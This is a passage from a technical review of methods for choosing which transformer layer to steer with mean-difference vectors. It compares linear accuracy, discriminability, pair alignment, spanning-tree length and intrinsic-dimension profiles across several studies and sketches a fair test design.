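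A more convincing result comes from the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer before the output step. It makes answers readable two to five layers earlier, but it was worse for choosing a steering layer. Steering at the layers it selected achieved 47% of the best effect for sequences, 8% for analogies and slightly below zero for arithmetic, though it achieved 88% for word transformations and the tuned lens found the best layer for geography. An answer that is readable only after a learned correction is therefore a poor sign that simple steering will work.

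### Which concepts steer at all

Billa's highest correlations concern which concepts can be steered, rather than which layer to use. Billa built 25 families with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia and metal or wood. Each answer had about 22 items in four templates. For the 24 families with usable results, Billa compared the highest linear accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-3.1-8B. The correlations relevant to choosing a layer, which are across layers within one concept, ranged from 0.63 to 0.92.

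In Gemma-2-2B, linear accuracy for the Europe/Asia family peaked at 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.198. Both figures were zero for ancient/modern. Families like ancient/modern account for part of the correlation. Among families with a linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. Each of these correlations is based on only 9 to 14 families. Linear accuracy is good at identifying concepts for which steering won't work, but in the smaller models it is much less reliable at ranking the rest.

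This can fail, as it did for even/odd, where linear accuracy reached 0.27 but steering added only 0.006. When Billa applied the output step to the steering vector, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above the target. The model could often produce the right answer, but the steering vector, which is the difference between the two averages, didn't point towards it.

Billa also trained a small neural network to correct each layer's activation before the output step, so as to find concepts that are present but not yet aligned with the output. It recovered more than 90% of the sequence answers from layer 5, long before the logit lens could. Billa predicts that SAE features might steer such concepts where mean differences fail, but did not test this. The network's results may overstate what the model has represented. On geography the network reached 100% accuracy, while the model was right 60%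 of the time, so the network probably learned some of the answers from its training prompts.

### Why single-token answers favour late layers

Every answer in Billa's main experiments is a single token, which may partly explain why late layers did best. The steering vector for sequences is the difference between activations on prompts whose answer is "November" and on prompts with other answers. Near the end of the model, much of that difference may be a direction that just promotes the word "November". Adding the vector there is close to inserting the word into the output, which requires little further computation in the remaining layers.

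A steering vector can't work by promoting one fixed token when the right token varies between prompts. Hundia and colleagues steered models towards preferring immediate rewards, using multiple-choice questions where the matching answer was equally often A or B. A vector that promotes one letter would help on half the questions and hurt on the other half. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, they used their measure to choose layer 21 of 42 for this behaviour. Steering there raised accuracy from 0.24 to 0.98, matching the best layer in their sweep. So the middle of the model can work very well for steering a behaviour, even though it was useless for Billa's factual prompts. The models and methods differ, but we'd expect this contrast if steering a behaviour relies on later layers to turn one vector into different words for different questions.

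Linear accuracy also requires a known correct token. Hundia and colleagues point out that behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) don't have one. Billa suggests using the first token of a longer answer, or the total probability of a set of suitable tokens, but these extensions have not yet been tested systematically.

### How well the examples separate

To measure how well the training examples separate, Hundia and colleagues project each activation onto $v_\ell$, which gives one number per example, and compute the discriminability index

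$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the averages of the two groups and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. The activations are already available from building the steering vector, so this costs almost nothing.

The tests covered Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on five behaviours: sycophancy, survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, hallucination and corrigibility (accepting correction). On multiple-choice questions, the best of the three top-ranked layers recovered a median of 97% of the gain available from the full sweep. The top-ranked layer's accuracy was on average 0.08 below the best layer's across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, but the gap was larger for hallucination, at 0.18 to 0.32.

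They also steered free-form answers, with a language model judging both behaviour and fluency. Each behaviour had 32 test prompts. How well the index chose a layer depended on which tokens supplied the activations:

| Activations used for the vector and the index | Median gain recovered, top layer | Median gain recovered, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
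| Last prompt token, before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Researchers usually measure dimension profiles at the last token of a text, so the poor result for the last response token is a reason for caution when using these profiles to choose a steering layer. A position that summarises a text well may not be the best place to find that layer.

These results are hard to interpret because the sweep covered only layers 10 to 31, which leaves out the last quarter of Gemma's layers. The main results also don't include a fixed middle layer or a random layer as a comparison.

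### A random layer for comparison

*TopoSteer* provides the missing random baseline for a closely related measure. One of its comparison methods is LayerNavigator, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025. It scores each layer by the sum of two terms. The first, discriminability, is the share of the variance along the steering direction that comes from the difference between the two groups. For groups of equal size it equals

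$$D = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4},$$

so a $d'$ of 2 gives 0.5 and a $d'$ of 4 gives 0.8. Since $D$ always rises with $d'$, the two would rank layers identically on the same activations.

*TopoSteer* reports results for $D$ alone on yes/no questions about six traits and behaviours, such as conscientiousness and self-improvement. When one layer was steered, the probability of the matching answer, averaged over five models, was 76.5% for the layer chosen using $D$ and 76.6% for a layer drawn at random from the middle third of the model. The success of $d'$ in the other study may therefore have come mostly from having many good layers to choose from. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the behaviours differ and *TopoSteer* rescaled the activations before computing $D$. *TopoSteer* also used one fixed strength, while Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer, which can make a layer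 work even if it does badly at the standard setting.

### How far the pairs agree

LayerNavigator's second term is consistency, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. It is high when the differences all point in roughly the same direction, so their average represents them well.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, use a similar measure, prompt-boundary alignment. They scale each pair's difference to length one, call the result $\hat v_i$, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of differences:

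$$\mathcal{A}(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j .$$

If $R$ is the length of the average of the $\hat v_i$, this equals $(NR^2 - 1)/(N-1)$, or nearly $R^2$ when $N$ is large. When the differences have similar lengths, LayerNavigator's consistency is nearly $R$. On the same activations, the two measures would then rank layers in almost the same order.

Robertson and colleagues generated five pairs of contrasting prompts for each concept and combined them with 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per layer. They measured alignment at the last prompt token, before the model starts to answer, but averaged over the response tokens to make the steering vectors, because those vectors steered better. They tested every fifth layer at three steering strengths. Layers with high alignment were more likely to steer well, and the best layers varied considerably between concepts.

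Robertson and colleagues then used alignment to narrow an automated search. The full search had 50 trials to find a good combination of layer and strength, with nine strengths available at every layer. Restricting it to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by 39.8%, averaged over three model families. The best score here is the best within the same run, so a restricted search that missed the best layer would have a lower score to reach. They report that the restriction largely preserved the best score, which makes this less of a concern. But searching fewer layers saves trials however they are chosen, so the 39.8% isn't all due to alignment. A search over the 15 middle layers would be a suitable control.

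Their work also suggests that choosing the layer is only part of the difficulty. They define a concept's "granularity" as how much its direction changes from question to question. Concepts with higher granularity took more trials (correlation 0.44) and reached lower best scores (−0.46), with each correlation accounting for about a fifth of the variation. For some concepts, a single averaged vector is a poor compromise between these directions at any layer.

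### Choosing the layer where the pairs spread out most

The method that *TopoSteer* proposes measures how widely the pairs' differences are spread, and prefers the layer where they spread out most. It works as follows:

1. Store the activations for both members of every pair at every layer.
2. At each layer, standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over all $2N$ activations.
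3. Subtract the negative member of each pair from the positive one. This gives a cloud of $N$ points, one for each pair.
4. Join the points with a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of straight lines that connects all of them with the least total length.
5. Steer at the layer or layers with the longest trees, using the ordinary steering vectors from the unstandardised activations.

Suppose four pairs have differences (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), and the tree has three lines of length 1.41, for a total of 4.24. If each point were twice as far from the average at another layer, the tree would be 8.49 long, but the average would still be (4, 0). The rule would therefore select the layer where the differences vary more, even though the steering vector is the same.

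Choosing the layer with the longer tree is close to the opposite of choosing by alignment. The average squared distance between two differences of length one is $2(1-\mathcal{A})$, so layers with lower alignment will generally have longer trees. The two studies used different token positions and only one standardised the activations, so both rules could have worked in their own settings, but they can't both be good general advice for the same activations. *TopoSteer* proves that when the spread grows and the group averages stay fixed, tree length rises and discriminability falls. This shows that the two rules can disagree, but it doesn't explain why the layer with the longer tree should steer better.

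The experiments used about 700 pairs per behaviour to build the vectors and 100 held-out examples to test them. They covered two models from the Llama 3 family and three from Qwen2.5, and each method chose one, two or three layers to steer at once. The table gives the probability of the matching answer, averaged over all these settings. The last column excludes Qwen2.5-3B, for reasons explained below.

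| Layers chosen by | All five models | Without Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| Random draw from the middle third | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| Discriminability alone | 77.1% | 81.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Longest tree, standard version | 78.9% | 83.1% |
| Longest tree, differences scaled to length one | 81.5% | 82.8% |

The paper reports 10 wins, one tie and four losses against LayerNavigator across 15 combinations of model and number of layers. That count matches the results of the version that scales every difference to length one. The standard version wins seven, ties one and loses seven, and its average is almost identical to LayerNavigator's. It beats the random draw in 12 combinations, while LayerNavigator does so in 13.

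The length-one version's better average comes mainly from Qwen2.5-3B, where it chose the last of the model's 36 layers for all six behaviours. Always steering at the last layer would have done exactly as well, so the increase from 64.3% to 71.8% is no evidence that the measurement helped.

The increase itself is also puzzling, because the matching answer was "Yes" in half of the training pairs and "No" in the other half, so a good steering vector must affect different questions differently. If the vector is added after the last layer, no attention module or MLP is left to produce those differences. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, the vector shifts the balance between "Yes" and "No" by the same amount on every question. This could correct a bias towards one answer, and the normalisation could change the model's confidence, but neither would help the model work out which answer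 matches the behaviour. Some of the measured "steering" was therefore probably bias correction.

In a further analysis, the researchers tried many other geometric scores, distances and numbers of layers, and kept the best combination for each model and behaviour after seeing the test results. These combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by 4.0 percentage points on average, but no single score was best throughout. Similarly, anyone who tried enough estimators, windows and peak definitions for dimension profiles on each concept would find a combination that appeared to work.

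They also compared the standard version with a trained method that chooses several layers for each input after testing candidate layers on labelled examples. The trained method averaged 81.3% and the standard version 78.9%. The whole evaluation took an average of 15.9 minutes per model with the trained method and 8.4 minutes with the standard version. For short yes/no answers, avoiding steering tests therefore saved only a few minutes and gave worse results. The saving would matter more for long answers that need a judge.

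Tree length is related to intrinsic dimension. For $n$ points spread over a shape of dimension $D$, it grows roughly as $n^{1-1/D}$. Doubling the number of points multiplies the length by about 1.74 when $D$ is 5 and by 1.87 when $D$ is 10, so comparing samples of different sizes gives an estimate of dimension. (The formula needs far more than $2^D$ points, so 700 pairs would be too few at $D = 10$.) But *TopoSteer* uses the length at one sample size, which also depends on how large the differences are. Doubling every difference doubles the length without changing the dimension. The results therefore don't show whether a high-dimensional cloud of differences predicts better steering, and they are even weaker evidence about the dimension of the activations themselves.

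### When the best layer depends on the input

Even a layer chosen for one concept may be a compromise between different inputs. *Where to Steer* examines this on 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about personas and AI risk, using Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers). The researchers steered the models on each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how fast the log-probability of the answer matching the concept rose, relative to the other answer, as the strength increased, and called this slope "steerability".

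Using the best layer for each question, instead of one layer for the whole dataset, raised average steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in the Llama model and 6.5 layers away in the Qwen model. These gains are an upper limit, because the researchers found each question's best layer by testing every layer.

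To get some of this gain on new questions, they trained a small network to predict the layer from an embedding of the prompt, and report that it consistently outperformed fixed layers. The network doesn't reduce the search, because each training question needs its own layer sweep. With 400 training questions, 32 layers and six nonzero strengths, that is 76,800 steered passes through the model for each behaviour. Training the network could be worthwhile for a system that will steer the same behaviour many times, but not for someone trying out a new steering vector.

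### What a general profile can't distinguish

All of these measures change when the concept changes. The following table compares them with a profile from general text.

| Measure | Labels it needs | Steering tests that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy | One correct token per prompt | None |
| Discriminability index | Positive and negative examples | 5 for one layer or 15 for three, instead of 110 |
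| Prompt-boundary alignment | Contrasting pairs | About 60% of the original trials |
| Spanning-tree length | Contrasting pairs | None |
| Per-input prediction | The best layer for each training prompt | A full sweep for training |
| Dimension profile of general text | None | None |

If someone labels a set of texts first as polite or rude, and then as about animals or not, the two sets of labels give different steering vectors and different values of $d'$ and $\mathcal{A}$, but the same intrinsic-dimension profile. Measuring the profile on the concept's own prompts would help only partly, because it would then depend on the prompts but still not on the labels.

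This limitation isn't serious if all concepts steer well at about the same layer. The best layers for Billa's five families were all between 22 and 24, and steering every family at layer 24 would have been worse by only 0.006 on average. LayerNavigator's choices for all six behaviours on Qwen2.5-3B were also between layers 21 and 25. A single layer per model may therefore be enough for concepts of a similar kind.

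The same relative depth may not suit every concept. Billa's factual prompts needed layers at about 0.9 of relative depth, while the preference for immediate rewards steered well at 0.5, though in a different model. In most of the models Cheng and colleagues studied, the first intrinsic-dimension peak fell between about 0.2 and 0.6 of depth. If the same is true of Gemma-2-2B, choosing that peak would place a factual steering vector before layer 17. Linear accuracy was close to zero in those layers, and steering at the middle layer had almost no effect. The global maximum might work better if it fell in a late peak, even though it was the worse choice for hallucination probes. *Geometry of Decision Making* reports a peak in MLP outputs that coincides with confident answers. Such a peak might also be late enough, but that would need checking in the residual stream.

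### Testing intrinsic dimension directly

A direct test would compare the layer chosen from a dimension profile with the results of a full steering sweep. The number of models matters more than the number of concepts, because a general profile gives only one layer per model. Testing 50 concepts on one model would measure precisely how good that layer is, but it would still test only one choice. Twelve models with six concepts each would be much more informative than three models with 24 concepts each.

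Several of the models should, like OPT-6.7B, have their first intrinsic-dimension peak well away from the middle of the network. Half the concepts should have one fixed target token, like Billa's, and half should be behaviours where the right words depend on the prompt. For each concept, the researcher would build a mean-difference vector at about 16 evenly spaced layers and try four strengths, scaled to the typical length of the activations at each layer. With 100 prompts for each of the 4,608 combinations of model, concept, layer and strength, the models would generate about 460,000 short answers.

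The researcher should set the peak rule and its window in advance, and split the prompts as in any fair sweep. Free-form answers also need a minimum fluency score, because very strong steering can produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for the target behaviour. The baselines should include the middle layer, a random layer, the relative depth that worked best in the other models, and the concept-specific measures above.

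For each model, the researcher should first find the single layer with the best average result over all six concepts and compare it with the best layer for each concept. No rule based on a general profile can do better on average than that shared layer. If the shared layer is much worse than the separate ones, a general profile is the wrong tool for choosing the layer, however well it locates the peak.

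If the shared layer does well, the next step is to compare the first peak with the relative depth taken from other models. The peak rule would need lower regret in at least 10 of the 12 models for a simple sign test to reach the 5% level. Models where both rules choose the same layer can't count towards those 10, which is another reason to include models with unusual profiles. Finding that the best steering layer for behaviours comes later in OPT, as its peak does, would be especially good evidence for the peak rule. If steering for factual concepts worked best near the output in every model, wherever the peak was, the first peak would be a poor rule for them.

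The same data could test a version of intrinsic dimension that depends on the concept. The researcher would apply TwoNN to the differences between paired examples as well as to the activations. With 700 pairs, the standard error would be at least 4%, which might be too large to separate neighbouring layers but small enough to detect a clear peak. Selecting by alignment tends to pick layers where the pairs agree, while selecting by tree length tends to pick layers where they spread out, so the researcher should decide in advance whether a high or a low dimension should count as evidence for a layer.
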